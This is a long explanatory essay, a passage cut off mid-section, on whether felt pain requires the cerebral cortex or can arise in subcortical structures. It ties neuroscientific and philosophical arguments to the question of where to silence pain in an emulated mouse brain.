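# Whether pain needs the cerebral cortex, and where to block it in a brain emulation

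## Pain pathways and what a brain emulation would copy

Neuroscientists disagree about which parts of the brain an animal needs in order to feel pain. Some think it needs a working cerebral cortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian cerebral hemispheres. Others think the brainstem and nearby structures beneath the cortex are enough. This disagreement matters for brain emulation, the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function from its measured structure and activity. Suppose an experimenter wants to study how an emulated mouse responds to injury without making it suffer. She silences its cortical pain areas, the regions of cortex that respond most reliably to painful stimuli (chiefly the somatosensory, insular and anterior cingulate cortex). This may stop the mouse's pain if pain needs the cortex, but the mouse could still be in pain if the structures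 beneath the cortex are enough.

The question of whether pain needs the cortex makes sense only if pain differs from the signals that usually trigger it. Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage. Pain is an experience, whereas nociception can occur without one, as when a person shifts posture to spare a joint and doesn't notice. The International Association for the Study of Pain's revised 2020 definition describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with "actual or potential tissue damage" or resembles an experience that is. The resemblance clause covers cases like phantom limb pain, where a person feels pain in a missing limb. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) reprints the definition with its notes.

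Two of the association's notes apply to the mouse. One is that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons, so a burst of firing on the experimenter's screen is not enough to establish that the mouse is in pain. The other is that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or a nonhuman animal, so the mouse could be in pain without being able to report it.

Distress is a wider term than pain and covers any unpleasant feeling, including fear and air hunger (the desperate need to breathe). A mouse could be free of pain and still be terrified, so an experimenter who cares about suffering has to think about both.

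### From a burnt paw to the forebrain

When a mouse steps on a hot plate, the heat activates nociceptors, which are nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. They convert the heat into electrical impulses that travel up the nerve to the spinal cord. In *Anesthetics and plants*, Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020) trace the mammalian pathway to show what plants lack, and note that there are different kinds of nociceptors. Some produce the sharp, well-located pain felt immediately after a pinprick, and others produce the unpleasant burning that arrives seconds later.

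The impulses reach the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord's grey matter that receives sensory fibres. A dense network of local neurons there excites or inhibits the cells that project to the brain, and the balance between excitation and inhibition determines how much signal those cells send. When inflammation or nerve injury upsets that balance, a light touch can hurt. The spinal cord also organises the fast reflex that pulls the paw away, which doesn't need the brain.

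Several tracts then carry the signal upward in parallel. The spinothalamic tract runs to the thalamus, a hub deep in the forebrain that filters sensory signals and distributes them to the cortex. Textbooks divide the pathways from there by function. A lateral system to the somatosensory cortex handles where the burn is and what it feels like, a medial system to the cingulate cortex its unpleasantness and the urge to do something about it, and a posterior system to the back of the insula its intensity. Van Strien and Hollmann think this division is too neat, because the pathways interconnect far more than it implies, no brain region deals exclusively with pain, and people often still perceive pain after substantial lesions.

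The spinoparabrachial tract instead ends in the parabrachial nucleus, a cell group in the pons (the middle part of the brainstem) that receives nociceptive signals along with other alarm signals. Fibres run from there to the amygdala, a structure in the temporal lobe that plays a large part in fear, and to the hypothalamus, which lies under the thalamus and triggers the release of stress hormones. None of these structures is part of the cortex, but they exchange signals with it, so the two routes influence each other in an intact animal. Other branches reach the midbrain's periaqueductal grey, which organises defensive behaviour and can increase or decrease the dorsal horn's output through descending fibres.

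### Where three kinds of cut fall

For more than a century physiologists have studied this system by cutting it, and the cuts fall at three levels.

| Cut | What the animal loses | How far a burn signal from the paw still travels | Responses that the remaining tissue can organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decortication | The cortex | To the brainstem, thalamus, amygdala and hypothalamus | Withdrawal, arousal, "fight or flight" changes, stress hormones, fear-related reactions |
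| Decerebration | The whole forebrain, or its connection to the brainstem | To the brainstem, including the parabrachial nucleus | Withdrawal, arousal, "fight or flight" changes |
| Spinal transection | The connection between the brain and the cord below the cut | To the dorsal horn | Withdrawal |

The last column follows the division of labour that Draguhn and colleagues describe. It shows that a withdrawn paw is poor evidence of pain, because the isolated spinal cord can withdraw a paw without the brain. After decerebration, the parabrachial nucleus still receives the burn signal but can't send it forward, because the amygdala and hypothalamus have been removed or lie beyond the cut. Decortication leaves the whole route to the amygdala and hypothalamus intact, which is why decorticate animals are so important in the dispute.

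Real operations are less precise than those in the table. Surgeons have made the decerebrating cut at different heights, so one animal keeps most of its periaqueductal grey and another loses part of it. After decortication, many thalamic cells that projected to the cortex die back, so the animal loses more than the surgeon removed. A spinal transection leaves the brain whole, and the mouse can still feel a burn on its nose because fibres from the face enter the brainstem directly. An experimenter working on an emulation could silence the cortex without any of this collateral damage, but this would not help her decide whether the mouse felt anything.

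### Participation, necessity and sufficiency

People arguing about the cortex and pain often shift between three claims. The weakest is that the cortex is normally involved in pain. Hardly anyone denies this, and evidence that the insula or the cingulate cortex becomes active when people are in pain supports only this claim.

A much stronger claim is that pain requires a working cortex. Draguhn and colleagues report that, on the dominant view, the hurtfulness of pain arises in the cingulate gyrus and the insula. They also describe an alternative, based on patients with damage to those two regions. The damage changes how intense the pain is, or how much attention the patient pays to it, but does not abolish it. Some researchers infer that a good part of the hurting arises lower in the brain, perhaps partly in the amygdala. The evidence from these patients is not enough to support that inference,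 because most of their cortex still works and could be producing the hurting.

The third claim is that subcortical structures are sufficient, meaning that they can produce felt pain without a cortex. If that is true, the cortex is not necessary, but the cortex could be unnecessary even if subcortical structures were not sufficient. Birds have no mammal-like cortex, but their enlarged cerebral hemispheres contain regions that Draguhn and colleagues regard as analogous to it. A bird might feel pain only by means of those regions, in which case pain would not need a cortex and the brainstem would still not be enough. Subcortical structures may also differ in what they can produce. Perhaps a decorticate mouse would feel pain because the thalamus, hypothalamus and amygdala together can produce it, while a decerebrate mouse would not because the brainstem alone cannot.

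A brain region can be necessary for pain without being where pain arises. Widespread damage to the upper brainstem causes coma, and a person in a coma feels no pain, but this does not show that pain arises in the upper brainstem, which may only keep the rest of the brain awake. The same caution applies to the cortex. The distinction matters less to an experimenter than to a theorist, because a switch that reliably ends suffering works whether it acts on the source of the pain or on something the source depends on.

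She may not have blocked pain, because she silenced only the cortical pain areas. Even if pain requires the cortex, it may not require those areas. Pain often survives large lesions in patients, so it could also survive her intervention, produced by the cortex she left running.

### What an emulation copies

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting state, by whatever internal means. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions,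 it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

A simulated mouse could squeal and lick its paw as if in pain without having anything that corresponds to a parabrachial nucleus. An emulated mouse would have the original mouse's pathway from the brainstem to the amygdala, provided that the modellers copied that part of the brain.

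The usual thresholds do not guarantee that a brain emulation would copy the pain pathways. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the target's neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million, so a model could lack seven million, far more than the parabrachial nucleus contains, and still qualify. Nociceptors and the dorsal horn lie outside the brain, so modellers must either add them or feed an artificial burn signal straight into the brainstem and thalamus. Another likely gap is neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Opioids and monoamines strongly shape pain, yet according to the same survey, current models still largely leave neuromodulation out. The survey also sets out a "minimal brain emulation", a baseline that grades such things as connectivity, cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation.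 A model that meets this baseline is a candidate for a faithful copy, but judging how faithful it is requires a separate comparison with the living brain.

### Flies, fish and mice by late 2026

The fruit fly is by far the furthest along of the three. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September researchers from Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, published a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

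A connectome records which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Much recent work builds on a fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The model fills these gaps crudely, giving every neuron the same parameters and scaling every connection by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error. It still reproduces circuit activity for feeding and grooming.

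Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, has since connected that model to a simulated body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop in which virtual taste and dust activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons steer the body. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and the system largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

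The fly walks and grooms convincingly, but lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model has the right brain, because a worm's wiring can also drive a fly's legs. Lifelike flinching would be weak evidence for the same reason. Two weeks after the company's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a preprint on a project, begun some months earlier, that trained a model based on a nematode worm's connectome to walk a virtual fly body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, acknowledges that his fly is "not a full blown copy".

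Researchers have matched brain structure to function better in the larval zebrafish than in any other vertebrate. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project, run with Harvard and Google, has a draft connectome of about 140,000 neurons from one six-day-old fish. The team had recorded the same fish's brain activity while it behaved. The proofreading, estimated at 35 person-years of work, is unfinished. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Lichtman and Engert, 2025) describes a second dataset, from a seven-day-old fish, with 30 million synapses and labels that mark more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory.

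Nobody has yet turned either map into a working emulation of the whole fish. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts activity across the whole brain, with a mean error below 0.02 in spike probability on a fish it had not trained on. The model learned from recordings, without copying the wiring, so it is a simulation in the sense above. The zebrafish also matters here because it may well be the first vertebrate that anyone emulates whole, and it has no cortex. On the view that pain needs a cortex, its emulation would not need a painkiller.

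Mouse emulation is a long way behind, and the experimenter's mouse does not yet exist. The largest volume densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and it is far from any region that relays the burn signal. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, and The New York Times reported in April 2025 that charting one would take decades or centuries with the methods of the time. Estimates have since dropped steeply, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts a full mouse connectome at about five years and $100 million. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon planned as of March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That is hard to reconcile with five years for the map alone, unless the company means to infer much of the wiring. Computing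 power is the lesser obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-scale model needs around 0.1 petaflops (10<sup>14</sup> operations a second) and one to two terabytes of memory. One current chip can deliver that speed but not that much memory.

People disagree about whether a brain emulation could feel anything if one existed. Within days of the release of the male fly's connectome, hobbyists had wired it to video games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reports that one version of Doom sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells whenever the fly took damage, to punish its mistakes. Some people online worried that this was torture. Mineault answered flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and he is probably right, given how much these models leave out. A faithful emulation of a mouse is a harder case. People who think feeling depends on a brain's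 causal organisation would expect the copy to feel, while those who think it depends on living tissue would not, and there is no agreed test to settle the question. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, called the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them.

The choice of which region to silence matters only if a faithful emulation can feel. In that case, the evidence about where to block pain has to come from living brains. An emulation implements the same internal causes as its original, so anything a mouse can still feel without its cortex, its emulation should also be able to feel without the copied cortex.

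## The view that pain requires the cortex

Most theorists have long assumed that consciousness arises in the cortex, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* If they are right, an experimenter could silence an emulated mouse's entire cortex, leave everything beneath it running, and be confident that the mouse felt nothing, however hard it struggled. Researchers who defend this view point to circuitry that they think only the cortex has, and to how much people can do without being aware of it.

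Both arguments start from the premise that behaviour is not reliable evidence of pain. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Brian Key (2014) points out that people with complete spinal cord injuries still pull a foot away from a harmful stimulus, although they feel nothing there. Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, has tried to specify what the cortex has that other structures lack.

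He extends the point to the brainstem with an experiment on rats. A rat whose paw is injected with formalin, an irritant, shakes and licks the paw, even after decerebration. Key doesn't think this means that the brainstem feels pain, because morphine reduces the licking when the forebrain and brainstem are still connected but has no effect in decerebrate rats. Morphine injected straight into the somatosensory, orbital or insular cortex also works. He concludes that morphine relieves pain that the forebrain produces. But the forebrain also sends down signals that regulate nociception in the brainstem and spinal cord. If morphine works through those signals, decerebration would stop it working no matter where the pain arises. Decerebration also cuts out the amygdala and hypothalamus, so it can't show that pain needs the cortex in particular.

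### Key's argument from circuits

Key's main argument rests on a principle he takes from bioengineering, that structure determines function. His examples in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) include walking and swimming, which depend on rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord in every vertebrate from fish to humans. If pain also depends on a particular kind of circuit, researchers can identify that circuit in humans, who can report pain, and then look for it in other animals. The argument runs as follows:

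1. To feel a stimulus, a nervous system has to process it in a particular way. Detecting it and reacting to it are not enough.
2. Only circuits with certain features can do that processing.
3. In humans, the circuits that do it are in the cortex.
4. Subcortical structures lack the necessary features.
5. So subcortical structures cannot produce felt pain.

The features mostly concern the cortex's layout. The human cortex has about 200 distinct areas, each with its own function. Many contain maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring patches of skin. The secondary somatosensory cortex and the insula map heat and pinprick to different places, which Key thinks helps to make them feel different. The cortex also has layers that keep different inputs apart. Signals from the thalamus arrive mainly in layer 4, and signals from other parts of the cortex arrive in layers 1 to 3. Minicolumns,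 which are groups of 80 to 100 neurons, run across the layers and pass signals forward from layer to layer and then back.

The last feature is connectivity, with dense local links between minicolumns and long-range links that run in both directions between areas, so an area late in the chain can alter the activity of an earlier one. Key thinks this feedback binds separate signals into a single experience. According to a summary by noigroup, an organisation that teaches clinicians about pain, Key places this process for pain in a "dynamic core" made up of the two main somatosensory areas and the prefrontal, anterior cingulate and insular cortex. Silencing the usual cortical pain areas but leaving the prefrontal cortex running would therefore leave part of this core intact.

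The evidence that these features matter for feeling is strongest for feedback. Magnetic pulses that disrupt signals returning to the primary visual cortex also disrupt people's awareness of what is in front of them. The evidence for layers is much weaker. Key cites mice in which researchers deleted the gene Pax6 from the cortex. The layers formed abnormally and the mice had neurological deficits, but this shows only that layers help the cortex to work, not that an animal needs them to feel anything.

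Key also concedes that the midbrain and hindbrain of some fish have layers, column-like modules and segregated sensory processing. He says they lack the feedforward and feedback pathways that bind information together, so his case against them depends heavily on those pathways. He adds that it is hard to see how such structures could sort their inputs into separate feelings of pinprick, heat, cold and cutting. He may be right, but an animal doesn't need to sort its pains to suffer. A mouse that couldn't tell a burn from a cut might still feel something awful. Maps, columns and specialised areas help explain how an animal tells one pain from another, but they explain much less well why pain is unpleasant.

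Dozens of commentaries followed Key's 2016 article, and many disputed its inference from humans to other animals. The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti objected that a structure could be necessary for pain in mammals but not in every organism. Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, compared pain with vision, which works well in animals with very different eyes and nervous systems. Key replied in *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016) that his critics were treating the brainstem as a black box. He argued that if it does the cortex's job by other means, as a propeller does the job of a jet engine, they should say where that mechanism is and how it works.

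That demand is fair, because anyone can say that some other region might produce pain. But nobody has explained how the cortex produces pain either. Key has listed features of the cortex without knowing which of them, if any, determine whether something is felt. Correlations also don't single out the cortex. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) finds substantial imaging evidence linking consciousness to the cortex, the subcortex and the cerebellum.

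Another commentator, Georg Striedter, pointed out to Key that a fish can swim without its telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium, whereas a primate with damage to its motor cortex is paralysed. Perhaps pain also depends on the cortex in primates and on lower structures in fish. Key answered that the basic machinery for rhythmic movement is in much the same place in all vertebrates, but that higher regions control it more in some than in others. Even a cat with a severed spinal cord can make walking movements if a harness takes its weight. This answer seems to help Striedter, because it describes a function that lower structures generate in every vertebrate but that a human can still lose through cortical damage, and pain could work in the same way.

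The possibility matters for an emulated mouse because rodents depend on their cortex much less than people do. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* describes rats without a cortex that can still find their way around landmarks and learn to avoid painful stimuli. Researchers on both sides of the debate cite these rats. Whether or not the rats feel anything, their abilities make human brain damage an unreliable guide to what a mouse needs its cortex for.

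### A mammalian cortex or something equivalent

People who think pain requires a cortex disagree about what counts as one. In the strict version, only the mammalian cortex counts. James Rose, a zoologist whose work Key builds on, comes close to this view. As Key summarises him, Rose argued that pain and emotion evolved recently, along with the cerebral cortex, and that fish have neither a cortex nor a homologue of it, meaning a structure inherited from the same ancestral part. Balcombe (2016), in *Cognitive evidence of fish sentience*, points out that the strict version also denies pain to birds, which contradicts the scientific consensus.

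Key avoids this by accepting functional equivalents. Birds have no layered cortex, but distinct regions of their pallium (the upper part of the forebrain, from which the cortex develops in mammals) act like the cortex's layers, and column-like units run across them. He also cites songbirds, whose motor regions send a copy of the song command to the auditory pallium, which helps them learn the song. Mice and primates have a similar circuit, which suppresses the auditory cortex while they vocalise. Key says that his features are necessary for pain but not sufficient, so having them doesn't establish that birds feel pain. Fish lack these features, in his view, because their pallium has no layers and handles sensory signals diffusely.

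The functional version is more plausible, but it makes the word "cortex" almost irrelevant. If a bird's pallium qualifies because of how it works, then anything that works the same way should qualify too, and a defender has to show in detail that the brainstem, thalamus and hypothalamus don't work that way. An emulated mouse has no biological cortex, only software that reproduces one. The obvious reason to think this software could support pain is that it does what a cortex does, which assumes the functional version.

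### Circuits that predict themselves

Key later relied even less on anatomy. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) say they do not claim that an animal needs a cortex to feel, because the burden of proof for that claim would be extremely high. They start from three principles of how brains are built: particular circuits perform particular computations, processing happens in stages, and separate regions carry out the stages. They then ask which computation an animal needs to feel.

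They answer that the brain must monitor its own processing, and that it does so by prediction. Suppose a burn signal S enters a mouse's pain pathway and will produce a response R further along. A forward model is a separate circuit that receives a copy of S and calculates a prediction of R, P<sub>1</sub> = f(S), without waiting for R. Another region, the comparator, subtracts the prediction from the actual response. The difference is the error, which goes back to the model, and the model adjusts f so that the next prediction is closer. A circuit that only stored a fixed answer for each stimulus would not count as a forward model, because it would have learned nothing about how the pathway turns inputs into outputs.

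Key and colleagues think one forward model is not enough, because the cerebellum uses such models to control movement and they regard the cerebellum as unnecessary for awareness. So they require a second model that monitors the first. It predicts P<sub>1</sub> from S and information from the rest of the brain, and it broadcasts the result widely. In their view, an animal that can feel pain must have separate regions for these tasks, axons that connect them in the right way, and signals that arrive in the right order.

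Key and colleagues tested the scheme on the fruit fly. A fly larva rolls away from a damaging stimulus using circuits in its nerve cord, and they found no forward model or comparator there. In the mushroom body, the fly's centre for associative learning, dopamine-releasing neurons do act as comparators. But these neurons mix signals about smell with signals about injury, and the circuit cannot monitor the pathway as a whole. Their conclusion that flies feel no pain is tentative. They say that they are defending a null hypothesis against people who claim to have refuted it, and that their model may be deficient.

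This improves on the list of cortical features, since a researcher with a connectome could search it for the required connections. An experimenter would learn more from the same search through a mouse's brainstem and hypothalamus than from the fly. The weak point is the link to feeling. Key and colleagues describe all three levels (the pathway and its two monitors) as preconscious, and they don't try to say what makes a prediction conscious. They call the arrangement necessary because damage to the relevant circuits disturbs human awareness, which brings back the problem of generalising from humans. In *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2022) try to do without behaviour and brain homologies altogether, but they still need some way to find out which computations go with feeling.

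The scheme also leaves out neuromodulators, on the grounds that they take seconds to act and pain is faster than that. This is reasonable for the sharp pain of a pinprick, but an ache or a sense of dread can last for hours, which is long enough for neuromodulators to contribute.

### Blindsight

The other main argument comes from people who respond to things they say they cannot see. Damage to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain leaves people blind in part of their visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, DB, who said he saw nothing in his blind area. When they flashed a light there and made him guess its location, he could point to it with surprising accuracy. Researchers call this ability blindsight.

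Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, uses blindsight to explain how an animal could react to the world without experiencing it. According to Scientific American's account of his reasoning, visual signals pass through subcortical structures to V1 and then sweep through higher areas of the cortex. This first sweep appears to be unconscious. People report seeing something only later, once feedback is circulating within the cortex. If a person can respond to a light without this feedback and without seeing it, an animal with no cortex may do everything it does without experience. Michel says that even seeing a dim light "would require something like the cortex". He attributes consciousness to mammals and to birds, whose pallium he accepts as equivalent to a cortex, but not to fish or insects.

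Michel generalises the point in *Consciousness doesn’t do that* (January 2026) by asking which mental functions require consciousness. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a signal to an event that follows after a gap. In humans this kind of learning seems to go with awareness, so some researchers take it as a sign of consciousness in animals. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), thinks Michel is right to challenge that inference, although he disputes one of the paper’s central claims. If Michel is right, the fact that a decorticate mouse learned to avoid a hot plate would not by itself show that the plate had hurt it.

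All this assumes that DB's reports are accurate. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Consciousness and criterion* that blindsight studies based on report are flawed because whether someone says "I saw it" depends on both the strength of the signal and the person's criterion, which is how strong a signal has to be before they will say yes. A patient with a very faint, odd impression of a flash may have a strict criterion and answer no, but he can still use that impression to guess correctly when the experimenter forces him to guess. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception*, Phillips proposes, as the default hypothesis, that a single conscious signal underlies performance on such tasks.

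Michel replies in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that being conscious of something is not the same as being conscious of the feature that the task tests. A patient might vaguely sense that something happened and guess a line's orientation correctly without consciously seeing the orientation. That would still be unconscious perception of orientation. This reply counters the view that any awareness of a stimulus amounts to full sight. It gives less support to the claim that an animal feels nothing at all, because a vague sense that something is wrong could be enough for distress.

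A more basic problem with applying blindsight to animals without a cortex is that people with blindsight still have most of theirs. They have lost V1, but visual areas beyond it remain active in the damaged hemisphere. Disrupting those areas with magnetic pulses impairs blindsight, so the unconscious processing is partly cortical. Blindsight is good evidence that a brain can guide behaviour without reported awareness, and it shows that some cortical activity goes unreported. But it does not show that subcortical activity is unconscious in a brain without a cortex.

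The vision that survives in blindsight is also limited. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, an exchange between Phillips and Ned Block, Phillips cites tests on DB and another patient, GY. GY can detect motion as a changing pattern of light but not as an object changing its position. DB matches colours purely by wavelength, without the adjustment for lighting that makes a white shirt look white at sunset. If unconscious vision is typically this limited, it does not explain well how any animal could behave flexibly without a cortex.

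Vision may be a poor model for pain. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, argues that researchers should have started with feelings, because people can perceive unconsciously but a feeling is conscious by its nature. This argument alone doesn't favor either side, since Key and colleagues also deny that pain can be unfelt. The question is still whether the brainstem's activity is pain or only nociception.

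The anatomy of pain is a better reason for doubt. Destroying V1 usually eliminates sight in the affected part of the visual field, whereas people often still feel pain after large cortical lesions. If a patient had lost all feeling of pain in her hand through cortical damage, but still snatched it away when someone burned it and could guess correctly when that was happening, she would be a much closer parallel to the decorticate mouse than DB is.

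Michel has said he would reconsider, and would be "blown away", if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage regained it while researchers stimulated a subcortical structure. He and Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist at MIT who takes the opposite view, have proposed using focused ultrasound to stimulate deep structures through the skull. Even that result would not be conclusive, because the stimulation might produce pain by exciting what remained of the patient's cortex. Defenders of the cortical view already give this explanation for cases in which deep-brain stimulation causes sudden fear or depression.

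### LeDoux on fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, of New York University, has applied similar reasoning to fear. He is known for tracing how rats learn to fear a tone that comes before a shock, and for showing how much this depends on the amygdala. He now thinks "fear circuit" is a misleading name for what he studied. The amygdala and connected subcortical regions detect a threat and trigger freezing, a racing heart and stress hormones. He calls these defensive circuits, and he thinks they work without consciousness. In his view, the cortex adds conscious fear when a creature represents itself as being in danger. Part of his evidence is that people can react physically to threatening pictures that appear too briefly for them to report.

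LeDoux places fear in the cortex because he accepts a higher-order theory of consciousness. *Joseph LeDoux’s theories on consciousness and emotions* (2019) explains that, in such theories, a representation in an early sensory region becomes conscious only when a later representation is about it. Supporters usually place the later representation in the prefrontal cortex. LeDoux gives this region a larger role than most neuroscientists do.

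If LeDoux is right, silencing an emulated mouse's cortex would prevent fear as well as pain, and an amygdala firing at full strength would be no cause for concern. But his evidence, like the evidence from blindsight, relies on people not reporting a feeling, which might have been too faint or brief for them to report. His account also makes it unclear whether even an intact mouse could feel afraid, because few animals have prefrontal areas much like ours. Anyone confident that ordinary mice can be terrified has a reason to doubt at least the prefrontal part of the theory.

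People who agree that consciousness needs the cortex still disagree about which part it needs. Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, distinguishes localists from prefrontalists. Localists think that activity in sensory areas is sufficient for conscious perception, given some background conditions, while prefrontalists think that the prefrontal cortex must be involved. Some localists argue that the prefrontal cortex becomes active in experiments only because subjects have to report what they perceive, but Michel rejects this argument. An experimenter who accepted the cortical view would have to choose between these positions before silencing one region and sparing another. She could avoid the choice by silencing the whole cortex, but that would leave very little of the mouse's normal response to injury to study.

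## The view that subcortical structures are enough

A mouse without a cortex keeps most of the circuits that organise its escape from a burn. Some researchers think those circuits can also make the burn hurt, and they reach this view in different ways. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker starts from how an animal decides what to do next. Solms and Panksepp start from feelings in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012). Marshall Devor, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Baron, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, start from pain and from experiments on anaesthesia.

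Merker, Solms and Panksepp, and Devor and Baron all write about the brainstem, but they mean different regions. Merker's system runs from the roof of the midbrain up into the hypothalamus and nearby parts of the lower forebrain. Solms and Panksepp's "upper brainstem" extends to the septal area, which is well inside the forebrain. The region Devor and Baron propose is in the brainstem proper, where the midbrain meets the pons. All of them would expect that a decorticate mouse could suffer. Only Devor and Baron's proposal clearly implies the same about a decerebrate mouse, which has lost its hypothalamus.

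### Merker on choosing the next act

Merker builds on the work of Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who in 1954 summarised 750 operations for epilepsy. Their patients had only local anaesthesia and could talk while the surgeons cut out large pieces of cortex, and the removals never interrupted their consciousness. Penfield and Jasper proposed that the brain completes its highest integration in an upper brainstem system that lies below the cortex but ranks above it in control. They also thought that this system normally works only by using the cortex. Merker goes further and argues that it can support a basic kind of consciousness when the cortex is gone. This matters for an emulated mouse because, if the brainstem system is indispensable but can't work alone, silencing the whole cortex would still end the mouse's suffering.

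To illustrate Merker's mechanism, suppose a thirsty mouse with a burnt paw can see water on one side and a dark hole on the other. Its brain has to decide which need is most pressing, which object to go for and which movement to make. Separate circuits could make these decisions, but each decision depends on the others. The hole is a better target if the mouse is already facing it, and the water is better if the mouse is desperately thirsty. A brain that makes all three decisions together can choose better with less effort. Merker calls this dependence the selection triangle.

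The three kinds of information come in different formats. Thirst is an internal state, the hole is a patch of light on the retina, and a movement is a sequence of muscle contractions. The image on the retina also shifts whenever the mouse moves its head or eyes, even if nothing in the room has moved. Merker proposes that vertebrate brains solve these problems with a simulation that places a model of the body inside a model of the surroundings, uses one set of spatial coordinates for both, and corrects for the animal's own movements so that the modelled world stays still. Needs then bias the competition between possible targets, and the output is a command to turn the eyes, head and body.

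He thinks the simplest version of this simulation is in the roof of the midbrain. The superior colliculus, a layered structure there, contains stacked maps of visual, auditory and tactile space and receives nociceptive signals. The hypothalamus, which regulates needs, connects to its deeper layers both directly and through the periaqueductal grey. The substantia nigra, which carries some of the output from the circuits that help select actions, connects to its middle layers. So information about targets, needs and actions comes together in a small block of tissue.

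Directions in the simulation are relative to a single point, which Merker places in the head of the simulated body. He suggests that a conscious subject occupies this point, which would explain why people seem to look out at the world from somewhere behind the bridge of the nose. The animal's needs appear in the simulation as feelings, which can influence what the animal does next. His example is breathing, which goes unnoticed while blood gases stay within normal limits. When they don't, the animal has to act on its surroundings, and it panics. On this account the midbrain could produce air hunger, and presumably the pain of a burn as well.

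Merker's account gives a location and a mechanism, which Key later demanded from his critics. But like Key's own account, it leaves a gap between the mechanism and feeling. Merker gives good reasons to think that a vertebrate would benefit from a shared simulation and that the midbrain has the connections for one, but much weaker reasons to think that running it feels like anything. Hardly anyone thinks that a video game suffers, even though it also puts a body in a stable world and picks targets for it.

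The theory is also hard to test by removing the colliculus, the structure most central to it. A macaque with a damaged colliculus can still move its eyes to a target, although its movements are less varied and it is hard to distract. Merker expects this because other circuits can do some of the same work. If they can, a monkey that still seems conscious after losing its colliculus is not evidence against his theory, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

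His case is stronger when he turns to how cortical damage affects the rest of the brain. In 1966 James Sprague reported on cats that had lost the visual areas of one hemisphere. They permanently ignored everything in the opposite half of their visual field. Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the cortical damage, or cut some of the fibres between the two colliculi, and the cats began turning towards moving objects in that half again. The likely explanation is that losing the cortex deprives the colliculus on the same side of input and leaves it under strong inhibition, some of which comes from the opposite side. The second operation removes part of that inhibition.

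The cats still couldn't tell patterns apart, and turning towards an object doesn't prove that they saw it. But a disabled midbrain caused part of what had looked like the loss of a cortical function. That weakens any argument, including Key's, that infers what the cortex does from what people lose when it is damaged. Similarly, if the emulated mouse stops reacting to burns when the experimenter silences its cortex, she may have stopped the reaction by upsetting the balance of its midbrain.

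### Solms and Panksepp on feeling

Merker treats feelings as one ingredient of the simulation, but Solms and Panksepp think feelings came first and that every other kind of consciousness developed from them. Panksepp spent his career studying emotion in animals. Solms's view that a feeling is conscious by its nature came up earlier in the discussion of blindsight.

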